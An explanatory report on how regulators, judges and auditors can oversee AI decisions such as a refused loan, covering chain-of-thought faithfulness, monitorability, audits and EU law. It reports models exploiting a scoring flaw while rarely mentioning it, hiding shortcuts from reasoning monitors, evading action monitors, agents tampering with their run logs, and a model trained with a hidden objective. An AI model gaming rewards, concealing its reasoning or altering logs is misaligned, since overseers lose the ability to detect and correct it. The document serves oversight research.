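The rate averaged 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek R1. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a second experiment, the researchers trained a model on tasks where a planted flaw in the scoring let it earn full marks for wrong answers. The model learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned doing so in fewer than 2 per cent of cases.

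Other researchers alter the written reasoning but not the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes experiments from 2023 by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short or inserted mistakes and found that the answer often stayed the same. In those cases, the answer did not depend on at least some of the steps they had removed or changed.

These rates are not fixed, and developers have since replaced the models that produced them. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, repeated the hint test on models that reason in words and on models that do part of their reasoning in internal numbers that nobody can read directly. The form of the reasoning mattered less than how much access the monitor had to the model's internals and whether the right answer limits what reasoning could support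 it. A loan decision leaves much more room for invented reasoning than a mathematical proof does, because almost any application contains something that would make a respectable reason for refusal.

The written reasoning of at least one leading model, GPT-6 Astra, contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than that of earlier models, according to OpenAI documentation quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

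### Penalizing the words

When a model's written reasoning reveals that it is cheating, an obvious response is to penalize it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the effect of doing so in a small training run that was not part of any released model. The penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. A shortcut means earning a high score without doing the task as intended, for instance by writing code that recognizes the test and prints the expected result.

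*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) reproduces a passage reporting that, over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of the solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26 per cent more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If shortcuts themselves increased by the same 26 per cent, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have thought the problem was going away.

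The likely reason is that a model can avoid such a penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the second may be easier to learn. Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was computed without the reasoning text, and the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is only one pair of small runs, but the comparison makes it hard to attribute the change to training in general.

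A lender could get the same result with good intentions. Suppose its staff find that the model's reasoning sometimes mentions an applicant's postcode, and they retrain the model until the mentions stop. Its loan refusals may be no fairer, and the auditor has lost the easiest way to notice if postcodes still affect them.

### Models that need the text less

Written reasoning can also become less informative without any such penalty. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) tracked two abilities through the stages of building a model: solving problems without writing any reasoning, and controlling what the reasoning contains when asked. A model with the first ability has less need to write out its steps, and one with the second could leave out important steps.

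In the study, models that were better at predicting text (those with lower perplexity) solved more problems without written reasoning, as did models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models could increase control. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies, because a model that could hide its reasoning may not do so. They still expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

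This is less reassuring than OpenAI's March 2026 report that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their reasoning and got worse at it with more training after the initial stage. Other companies' models may already have been different. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling its reasoning, which nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not yet exist.

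The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests leading models before release, sees a similar trend. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that recent models can solve harder problems without visible reasoning than their predecessors could. In the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

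The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes a training method that makes written reasoning more informative about what the model will output, without telling the model which behaviour monitors are looking for. No particular monitor gives feedback during training, so the model has no monitor to learn to evade. The method restored much of the missing monitorability in models that the researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, and it also helped with ordinary models. It will need testing on the largest models before overseers can rely on it.

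### Evidence or explanation

The best argument for reading the text anyway is that a model often needs it. A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many sequential steps it can do before producing a token. For a longer calculation, it has to store intermediate results somewhere, and the written reasoning is the obvious place. A model planning an attack on a computer network over several hours would probably have to write down some of the plan. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the UK institute still considers monitoring useful for behaviour that requires long reasoning, and that models have difficulty keeping something out of their reasoning when it runs to tens of thousands of words.

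Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* for monitoring AI systems by reading their reasoning. The paper has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK institute. They accept that this kind of monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, but say the same is true of every known oversight method. They recommend using it alongside other safety methods, and they ask developers to consider how their decisions might make it less effective. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* adds that reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

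The argument from necessity is weakest for decisions like the refused loan. A model can add up a few facts about an applicant and compare the total with a limit in a single pass, so it may not need to write out its reasoning. An overseer can therefore learn more from the written reasoning of an agent that spends a day on a task than from the paragraph a lender's model writes before refusing a loan.

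Barez, Wu and colleagues argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026, first released in 2025) that people should not treat written reasoning as an explanation at all. In *CoreThink*'s (2025) summary of their view, written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliable interpretability, and it can mislead people in fields such as law and healthcare. It is insufficient because it often departs from the process that led to the answer, and unnecessary because researchers can investigate that process in other ways, as Lindsey and colleagues did with addition.

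*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) replies that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. The steps in the text may all have affected the answer, even if the hint did too. This is a fair criticism of using mention rates as the only measure, since an incomplete account need not be false.

But the reply doesn't make the text adequate for most overseers. The hint experiments count only cases where the hint changed the answer, so a text that omits the hint leaves out something that affected the result. If a model rejects an applicant from one district but would have accepted the same applicant from another, a paragraph about income omits the factor the regulator is checking for. Barez et al. seem right that the text should not count as an explanation until someone has tested it, though it still seems worth reading before then, as Korbak et al. argue.

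The value of a system's account of its reasoning depends on which factors it mentions. Suppose a lender's model relies on postcode in 20 of every 100 refusals and mentions it in a quarter of those, roughly the rate at which Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used. Suppose also that the model never claims to have relied on postcode when it didn't. Five explanations will then mention postcode, and each is strong evidence that it played a part. Of the 95 that don't mention it, 15 still come from refusals that relied on it. Reading one of these lowers the chance that postcode played a part only from 20 per cent to about 16, so the judge learns little from it.

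### What each reader may infer

The applicant can check the system's account for mistakes. If it mentions two missed payments and there were none, the applicant has reason to contest the error whether or not it decided the outcome, since it suggests that the lender's information is wrong. The account is a poor guide to reapplying, because a statement like "An income of £45,000 would have been enough" is only a prediction by a system that may not use the method it describes.

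A judge may treat the model's explanation as a record of the reason given with the decision, and ask whether that reason is lawful. The judge can't infer from it that there was no other reason. If the lender wants the court to believe that postcode had no effect, it should show what the model does when only the postcode in the application is changed.

A researcher can treat the model's written reasoning as a list of hypotheses about what affected its decision. Deleting the sentence about income, or changing £30,000 to £45,000 in the reasoning but not in the application, will show whether the decision depends on what the model wrote. An auditor can adapt the hint experiments by changing one detail in many realistic applications, running each version several times to allow for chance, and counting how often the reasoning mentions a detail that changed the result. If the rate is low, the auditor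 can't assume that a detail had no effect because the reasoning leaves it out, and even a high rate is reassuring only about the details the auditor tried.

Both should first check that they have the actual reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what AI companies show their customers and finds that OpenAI supplies summaries rather than the reasoning itself, while some Anthropic models omit the reasoning by default. A model writes the summary too, and may leave out the one sentence that mattered. A lender that buys its model from such a company may never have seen the original reasoning, so the auditor has to get access from the supplier or work without it.

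A regulator who compares refusals across districts has the least use for individual texts, but can ask whether the lender's safeguards depend on the model's written reasoning and when anyone last tested how much that reasoning reveals. How much it reveals may change with each new version of the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that developers already file such evaluations with the EU's AI Office under a code of practice.

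### When a log is better

Many questions about a decision concern what happened, and a log is better evidence of that than any account from the model. For the refused loan, a useful log would contain the application as the model received it, every document and database the system opened, each action it took, and the name of anyone who approved the result, with the time of each step. If the applicant suspects that the lender looked at their social media posts, the list of opened sources can settle the question. If the lender claims that a senior employee reviewed the refusal, the log may show that she approved it four seconds after it reached her screen, which is too little time to review it.

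*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists missing audit trails among the failures that prevent anyone from reconstructing an incident. Audit trails matter most with agents, which can take many actions between human checks. A model's later summary of those actions is a self-report and, like the one about carrying the 1, may not describe what the model actually did.

The log can prove that the postcode was in the application but not that it affected the score, so a question about causes still requires experiments on the model. A list of actions is also not always enough to detect misbehaviour, since UK AISI found that recent models are better than earlier ones at evading a monitor that has access only to their actions. Its *Technical primer* (2026) therefore defines monitorability broadly, in terms of actions, outputs and any other available evidence.

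The system must also be unable to alter the log. According to ifeng.com (凤凰网), OpenAI has reported that its agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. The agents' written reasoning stayed transparent in those cases, so an overseer who had kept only the logs would have lost the better evidence. Ordinary software that the agent can't alter should write the log, and somebody other than the agent's operator should hold a copy.

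## Deciding when to rely on an auditor

A judge can order the lender to hand over its log, but probably can't interpret it. The same is true of a patching result or a list of cases where a surrogate's output differs from its model's. Most people who make oversight decisions will never check such material themselves, and must decide whether to act on a report from someone who has.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argues that relying on other people in this way can be rational. He lists things he believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor. He could look into any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to look into them all. Instead, he has good reasons to believe that somebody else has good reasons to hold them. A person can have such reasons without being able to do, judge or even follow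 the expert's research. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more.

Reasons for relying on an expert concern the expert and add nothing to the evidence on the subject. When a regulator learns that a competent auditor has tested a lender's model, the case for the model is no stronger than it was when only the auditor knew about the tests. So a chain of such reasons has to end with someone who holds the evidence. If the regulator relies on a certificate, the certifier relied on a summary, and the lender wrote the summary from its own figures, then no one in the chain who is independent of the lender holds any evidence.

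Hardwig also holds that laypeople may raise objections but should let the expert decide whether the objections are any good. He makes an exception when laypeople have reason to think the expert is biased, lying or protecting colleagues. Such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to another expert, who can test the arguments directly.

This seems right about technical findings, but audit reports often contain value judgments too. "The model is fair" combines a finding about refusal rates with an opinion about how large a difference between districts is acceptable, and an auditor's training gives them no special authority on what is acceptable.

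The auditor may also be a group of people. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either people can know a result without having the evidence for it, or only the group knows it. An audit of a large AI system is likely to divide the work similarly, so the audit report should name whoever checked each finding.

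### Choosing between auditors

Suppose the lender's auditor finds that the model puts no district at a disadvantage, and a consumer group's auditor finds that it puts at least one at a disadvantage. Hardwig holds that when experts disagree, a layperson must suspend judgement or choose on some non-rational basis, unless there is a way to rank the experts. Goldman (2001) is more hopeful, and in *Experts* he lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts who agree, other experts' opinions of them (including their qualifications), their interests, and their track records.

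Much of an expert's argument is "esoteric", meaning that a novice can't tell whether it is true. But the novice can still notice whether experts answer each other's objections. If the consumer group's auditor objects that the lender's tests left out self-employed applicants, and the lender's auditor never replies, that is some evidence that the consumer group's auditor knows the subject better. A smooth delivery is much weaker evidence, because auditors can be coached to speak well.

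Counting experts works only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes's rule, which says how far new evidence should change a person's confidence. Let H be the claim that the model meets the standard. If auditor X approves the model, the odds on H are multiplied by

P(X approves | H) ÷ P(X approves | not H)

and if auditor Y approves it too, they are multiplied again by

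P(Y approves | X approves, H) ÷ P(Y approves | X approves, not H)

Suppose X approves 90 per cent of models that meet the standard and 30 per cent of those that don't. The first ratio is 3, so if X approves a model, a regulator who began at even odds should now be 75 per cent confident that it meets the standard. If Y copies X, Y will approve the model whether or not X was right, so the second ratio is 1 and the regulator's confidence stays at 75 per cent. If Y works independently and has the same error rates, the second ratio is also 3, and Y's approval raises the regulator's confidence to 90 per cent.

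Most real second opinions fall in between. Say Y chooses new test cases but runs them with X's software, and so approves 95 per cent of the good models that X approved and 60 per cent of the bad ones. Confidence then rises only to about 83 per cent.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady thinks that an opinion that depends on another can sometimes add evidence, and that Goldman's proof to the contrary makes an illegitimate assumption. The choice of whom to copy might provide such evidence. An experienced bank that adopts X's verdict may have picked X with care, which would be a reason to think better of X but not a second test of the model.

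An expert's interests are often easier to find out about than their competence. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the reports sponsored by non-profit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The lender pays its auditor, which raises a similar concern. Guerrero calls such situations "strategic expertise" and notes that people often have no particular grounds to distrust an expert but no good grounds to trust them either.

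A whole field can also share a bias. Researchers who compete for funding may overstate the strength of their evidence to outsiders, and Goldman warns that novices will find this hard to detect. A regulator who doubts a claim about a model's internal parts should therefore ask someone outside interpretability research as well as a second specialist.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. Few people can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. If someone repeatedly predicts such events correctly, a novice can recognize that they must have special knowledge without sharing it. A regulator could likewise ask auditors for predictions that will be easy to check later, such as next quarter's refusal rate for self-employed applicants. This would help less with claims like "this model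 has no hidden objective", which events may never confirm or refute.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* goes further than any of these criticisms. It doubts that novices who try to choose between conflicting experts will reliably end up with better-justified judgements. That doubt may well be right about an applicant who has an afternoon to compare two strangers' reports, but a regulator who appoints auditors for years can collect the evidence that the applicant lacks.

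### What an auditor can pass on

Even a trustworthy auditor may be able to give a regulator knowledge but not understanding. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that one person can give another understanding only indirectly, as a good teacher can by recreating the conditions in which a student may reach it. Alison Hills agrees that testimony is not usually a good way to acquire understanding. In the standard illustration, a boy is told that faulty wiring burned down his house, so he knows why it burned down, but he doesn't understand how faulty wiring could start a fire.

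*Testifying Understanding*, by Kenneth Boyd, replies that this is true only when the thing is hard to understand. In baseball, a pitcher sometimes lets a strong batter walk to first base so that the batter can't hit the ball and bring a runner home. A spectator who knows the game but not this tactic understands it on hearing the reason, because the reason connects to what they already understand about the game. What counts as easy varies from person to person. An experienced boxer may learn how to fight a left-hander from one sentence, while a beginner would need weeks in the gym.

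Zagzebski could answer that the spectator still does the grasping. Boyd accepts that but points out that a listener also has to interpret a speaker's words to gain knowledge from them, and nobody thinks this stops knowledge from passing between people.

His account suits oversight well because its answer depends on the reader. Suppose an auditor reports that the lender's model treats irregular income as missing income. A regulator who used to work in lending may see why the model rejects so many self-employed people, and expect it to accept a freelancer who is paid a fixed monthly fee. A judge without that background may learn that the report is true but be unable to draw either conclusion from it.

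Understanding a whole subject is harder to convey. Gordon (2016), in *Social epistemology and the acquisition of understanding*, recalls a philosophy course in which the students believed everything an excellent lecturer said about a difficult theory but still did not understand it. Gordon understood it only after going home and drawing diagrams. A speaker can help by supplying missing facts, correcting false beliefs and pointing out connections, often more effectively by asking questions, as counsellors do, than by making statements. So a regulator may gain more from spending an hour trying out cases with the auditor, who corrects any mistakes, than from reading another fifty pages of report.

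### When reliability can replace explanation

The decision-maker may not need an explanation at all, even a second-hand one. Maya Krishnan regards interpretability as a means to ends that people can often reach without it, and she would rather test for fairness directly. If the end is justified belief in a system's results, evidence that the system is reliable may be enough.

In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) consider when to trust computer simulations, which can take far more steps than anyone could check. They argue that researchers are justified in believing a simulation's results if it gives trustworthy results most of the time, a view they call computational reliabilism. They borrow an example in which a good cup of espresso makes another good cup likely only if the machine is reliable, because a bad machine makes a good cup only by luck.

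They name four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

1. verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
2. robustness analysis, which checks whether quite different models give the same result;
3. the record of past successes and failures;
4. expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself because it can be idiosyncratic.

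The researcher must also be able to defend these sources. If a verification method is unreliable, passing it proves little. Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain of checks ends.

In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) extends the theory to machine learning and tests it on a network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016. They used more than 1,850 identity photographs to train it to tell criminals from other people by their faces. It scored 0.954, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. When they retrained it with the labels "criminal" and "non-criminal" assigned at random, accuracy fell to 48 per cent, which suggested that the original network had found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that no one is justified in believing the network's classifications, however accurately it sorts photographs, because facial features are no basis for calling someone a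 criminal.

Durán is right about the network, but the case also shows how demanding his theory is to apply. With that score, the network seems to meet the requirement that outputs be true most of the time. To reject it, he has to bring in scientific standards and the judgement of a research community. Somebody must then decide which standards matter, and an explanation could help them. He concedes in a footnote that a method that revealed which features the network used might give grounds for judging it.

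Loans raise a more basic difficulty because nobody can observe how reliable a refusal is. A lender finds out when an applicant it approved defaults, but it never finds out that an applicant it refused would have repaid. Its record can therefore look excellent even if it turns away hundreds of good borrowers.

Rare harms are also hard to rule out by testing. If a system causes a certain harm with probability p in each case, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that p is below some limit, a tester needs about 3 divided by that limit tests without a single failure. For a limit of one in 10,000, that is about 30,000 tests. A lender can run that many applications through its model overnight, but testing an agent that spends a day on each task would take 30,000 days of running time.

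All these figures also hold only if future cases resemble the tests. Grote argues in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem in medicine partly because it can prevent people from ensuring that a model works on new patients. Likewise, a lender's old record can't show whether its model will work in a new town.

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) rightly claims only that reliability provides "defeasible" reasons to act on an output, meaning reasons that new information can cancel. Such reasons are usually enough for a spam filter or a weather forecast. A judge who must state the lender's ground for refusing an applicant needs something else, because even a perfect track record would not reveal that ground.

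### Letting a machine check

Mathematics now offers an extreme example of reliance without understanding. The newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude, and it ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Reading it at one line a second, without sleeping, would take a person more than six months.

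The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis is true whether or not anyone can follow the proof. Someone who believes it because the proof checker Lean accepted the proof has excellent grounds but may not know why it is true. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the mathematician Michael Rubinstein reports that his own computer checks also confirmed a 76,000-line version, which gives mathematicians a better chance of learning why the hypothesis is true.

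Lean can establish that a proof's steps lead to the formal sentence at the end, but a mathematician still has to confirm that this sentence means what people mean by the Riemann hypothesis. That takes far less reading than the proof. This is a good model for delegation in general, with the reader examining the claim closely and leaving the steps to a checker with an outstanding record.

Claims about AI systems are harder to treat this way because they are seldom stated exactly. "The model never refuses someone because of their postcode" could mean that changing the postcode never changes the result, or that districts have equal refusal rates. Proving the first would not help a regulator who wanted proof of the second.

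Proofs about networks exist on a small scale. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small networks to pick the largest of a few numbers, and wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies that guarantee a minimum accuracy. Wu and colleagues used such guarantees to test explanations of the card-shuffling networks. Trying every input is one way to prove a minimum accuracy without understanding the network, but four numbers with 64 possible values each give nearly 17 million inputs. A shorter proof must rely on facts about how the network works, so that most inputs don't have to be checked.

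They found that shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and that more faithful accounts of the mechanism gave better guarantees. An auditor might otherwise treat explanations and guarantees as alternatives, but here the explanation makes the guarantee practical to prove. The main obstacle to extending this to larger networks is that a proof has to allow for many small irregularities in the weights, and these allowances add up until the guarantee is worthless. A regulator assessing a commercial language model therefore has to rely on people and their tests.

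### Reproducing, challenging and bounding a claim

An auditor who only reads the lender's report and finds it plausible adds little to it. To be worth relying on, an auditor should be able to reproduce each finding from the original files, challenge it with tests that the lender did not choose, and state which version of the model and which applicants it covers, and how often it may be wrong.

Lan and colleagues list common faults in interpretability experiments, with a check for each. Here are four of them, applied to the earlier finding that one component of the lender's network carries three quarters of the effect of a low income.

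| Fault | Check | Application to the income finding |
|---|---|---|
| The explanation fails outside the cases that suggested it | Try altered inputs and cases held back from the original study | Repeat the patching for applicants with other incomes, from other districts |
| The researcher shows only favourable examples | Use random or complete sets of cases, and report failures | Patch 500 applications chosen at random and list those with no effect |
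| The method finds patterns even where there are none | Run it on a random network or with scrambled labels | Repeat it on an untrained copy of the network, where the finding should disappear |
| The evidence is only a correlation | Intervene on the network | Switch the component off and see how far income still affects the score |

Some methods need further checks. When using activation patching, the auditor should try several kinds of corrupted input and see how much the result changes. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read some property from a network's activations, may find information the network never uses, so the auditor should follow it with an intervention. A feature from a sparse autoencoder may seem to stand for "low income" but stay inactive for some low-income applicants, so the auditor has to look for those misses.

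Lan and colleagues warn against treating this list as definitive. Passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour, they say, and nobody should trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it. Wu and Zhang's face classifier, which passed the scrambled-label check when they ran it, is a good example of the danger.

They also want checking to continue after publication. A failed replication of an interpretability result may exist only in a chat server or a social media thread, where an auditor is unlikely to find it. They propose a shared platform for such results, and a system that records which assumptions, experiments and earlier claims each new claim depends on. If an experiment failed to replicate, an auditor could then see which certificates had relied on it.

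A bounded finding might read, "In version 3 of the model, we changed only the postcode in 3,000 applications from employees, and the decision changed in 12." The regulator can tell that this finding doesn't cover the self-employed or version 4. "We found no evidence of postcode bias" leaves out both limits, and an auditor who had run ten tests could truthfully write it.

### The auditing game

Researchers can test how well audits work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built a language model with a hidden objective and asked teams to find it.

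The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. The documents described 52 supposed biases in these programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of the biases. Afterwards it also exploited biases they had never rewarded, so it seemed to have learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly.

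Four teams who knew nothing about this training then investigated the model for worrying behaviour and its causes. Three had access to the weights and the training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included sparse autoencoders, prompts designed to make the model reveal the objective, and searches of the training data. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, and it did not find the objective.

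This is good evidence that access matters, but weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the fourth team lacked the training data as well as the weights, and the data contained documents that described the biases. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. The teams were also playing a game in which they could expect to find something. In a routine audit, the fourth team might well have reported finding no hidden objective, and a regulator would have had no way to distinguish that report from one about a model that had none.

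In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) later had AI agents investigate the same model. A single agent found the objective in 13 per cent of attempts, and pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42 per cent. Anyone relying on an audit should ask for success rates like these. A clean report deserves only modest weight if the auditor has found planted objectives in four models out of ten.

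### Claims that tests cannot support

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) say in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that outside auditors are normally in the fourth team's position. They accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for showing that a model has some ability, or for measuring bias. They object to using these tests to show that something is absent, such as a hidden objective or a disposition to deceive, because a model that hides such a property whenever it is tested produces the same test results as a model that never had it.

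As with the copying auditor, if a clean record is equally likely whether or not the property exists, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the record should not change anyone's mind. But this argument assumes that the model hides the property perfectly. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If the model would always conceal such an objective, a clean record leaves the figure at 10 per cent. If it would reveal it half the time, a clean record lowers the figure to about 5 per cent. So behavioural tests can provide evidence that a property is absent without verifying its absence. The strength of that evidence depends on how well the model can recognize a test and control its behaviour, which auditors would have to measure separately.

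Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't check it under comparable conditions, or if the evidence doesn't support a conclusion that strong. A fragile claim may still be true. They define the "audit gap" as how far outside evaluators' access falls short of the access needed to verify a claim. Their scale of access runs from a model's outputs, to documentation, to partial access to its internals, to full access.

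They reviewed 21 laws, guidelines and frameworks from 2019 to early 2026, and examined seven closely. None of the seven gave evaluators the access needed to verify every claim. Singapore's testing scheme, AI Verify, came closest, because many of its tests concern things that evaluators can establish from behaviour. California's SB-53 did worst. It kept an earlier bill's claims about catastrophic risk but dropped that bill's requirement for a third party to assess safety.

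Their ratings depend heavily on judgement. They measure what evaluators such as METR and the UK institute could routinely get under voluntary agreements in 2024 and 2025, so they may be out of date. As Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge, a company can also comply with some of these rules by filing documents, without anyone verifying the underlying claim. This is arguably more worrying, because a decision-maker may mistake compliance for verification.

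More access would help only if auditors had methods that could use it. Seth and Sankarapu report that sparse autoencoders have done worse than simple probes or even random baselines on some practical tasks. They conclude that internal methods are necessary for these claims but not yet sufficient. Barez and colleagues say it is unclear whether current mechanistic methods are suitable for the serious failures that behavioural methods miss.

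In one of the best results, from a study that Seth and Sankarapu cite, probes caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe this accurate would catch nearly all of the 100 deceptive responses among 100,000, but it would also flag about 1,000 honest ones, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct. That is good enough for choosing which responses to investigate, but far too weak for accusing a model of deception. The researchers also needed examples of honest and deceptive responses, which auditors may not have for a new kind of deception.

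Seth and Sankarapu propose a trial in which developers who already give evaluators early access would add probes, activation patching and comparisons of the model before and after training. This seems sensible even though the methods are immature, because auditors can't build a track record with tools they never use. Until they have one, an audit of the model's internals that finds no problems should reassure a regulator somewhat more than a behavioural audit that finds none, but it should not count as proof.

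### What to grasp and what to delegate

A decision-maker can leave the technical work to an auditor but has to understand what the auditor concluded and what that means for the decision. The following steps separate the technical work from what the decision-maker has to understand.

1. Write down the claim that the decision depends on, in terms that would allow someone to show it was false. "The model is fair" won't do. "Changing only the postcode alters fewer than one decision in 100" will.
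2. Set the standard before seeing the results. How large a difference between districts is tolerable, or how much risk is acceptable, is for the person who answers for the decision, and no technical skill settles it.
3. Ask what evidence the claim needs and whether the auditor had access to it. Tests can show that an ability is present or estimate how often an error occurs. A claim that a hidden property is absent calls for access to the weights and training data as well, and will remain uncertain even then.
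4. Delegate the experiments, the statistics and the choice of method, but have the auditor reproduce, challenge and bound each important finding.
5. Check the auditor. Find out who pays them, how often their past findings held up, whether they have found planted faults, and whether any second auditor did separate work.
6. Agree on what would end the reliance, such as retraining, a new group of applicants or a failed replication.

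In the refused loan case, a regulator who follows these steps needs to understand that the postcode finding covers employees and version 3, and that the lender may not apply it to anyone else. The regulator doesn't need to know how the auditor generated the test applications.

If the auditor lacked the necessary access at step 3, honesty and skill can't make up for it. The decision-maker should then treat the property as possibly present and choose conditions that would limit the harm if it were. For an AI agent, these might be narrower permissions and human approval for any irreversible action.

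## Explaining a decision to a court and to the person affected

A regulator can agree with an auditor on what to test before anyone complains, but an applicant usually has only a refusal and must ask the company behind it for an explanation. The leading EU case on what that company owes the applicant is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which concerned a phone contract. The Court of Justice of the European Union decided it on 27 February 2025.

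### A contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract with a customer whom the judgment calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". People have a right to this under Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that anything more than it had already told her was a trade secret.

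The firm had told CK a score, and that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that CK could not understand from this how the firm had arrived at its forecast of her behaviour. That decision became final, but the firm told her nothing more. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the decision, thought the firm had done enough. CK then took the matter to Vienna's Administrative Court.

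That court appointed an expert to determine what the firm should hand over. The expert's list had four items:

- the personal data behind each factor in the score, such as CK's date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula that produced the score;
- the value the firm had given CK on each factor;
- the exact intervals within which different data get the same value (for instance, if the firm treats everyone aged 25 to 34 alike).

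With these, CK could recalculate her own score, but she could not tell whether the firm had used that formula. The expert therefore wanted her to have a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, all calculated by the same rule.

The information CK had received, including her score, showed very good credit standing, yet the assessment behind the refusal treated her as a bad risk for €10 a month. The Vienna court saw clear signs that the firm's information was false. It asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR lets people verify what a company tells them, because otherwise any company could give an incorrect explanation. The firm's account had already failed the standard of behavioural faithfulness, since it led to a different result from the one the operator acted on.

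### One reader to understand, another to check

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation is mainly meant to let her express her view of the decision and contest it, as Article 22(3) of the GDPR entitles her to do, so it must be concise, intelligible and easy to obtain. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, and the complexity of the system does not excuse a failure to explain it. The Court suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much a change in CK's data would have changed the result, which is in effect a counterfactual explanation.

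One paragraph of the judgment requires only that people can understand which of their data the company used, and a bare list could meet that requirement. The Court of Justice of the European Union's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which fits the rest of the judgment better.

CK could use her right to see her own data to demand the profile behind the refusal, and the firm had to explain why that profile differed from what it had told her.

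If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which normally denied access when it would compromise a trade secret.

The expert wanted CK to be able to understand the score and verify it. Under the ruling, CK gets an explanation she can follow, but the material needed to check it may go only to an authority or a court. This is sensible up to a point, because most people can do nothing with a formula, and a list of other people's scores might reveal private information about them.

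However, this arrangement may leave the company's explanation unchecked. The Vienna court had asked whether the authority could use the protected material to check independently that the company's account was accurate. The Court of Justice replied only that the authority must use it to decide how much the person may see, which a judge could do without testing the explanation. If a company claims no secret and just sends a short, plausible letter, the authority or court may receive nothing. National courts can still test such letters, and the words "actually applied" give them a reason to, but someone must first suspect that a letter is wrong.

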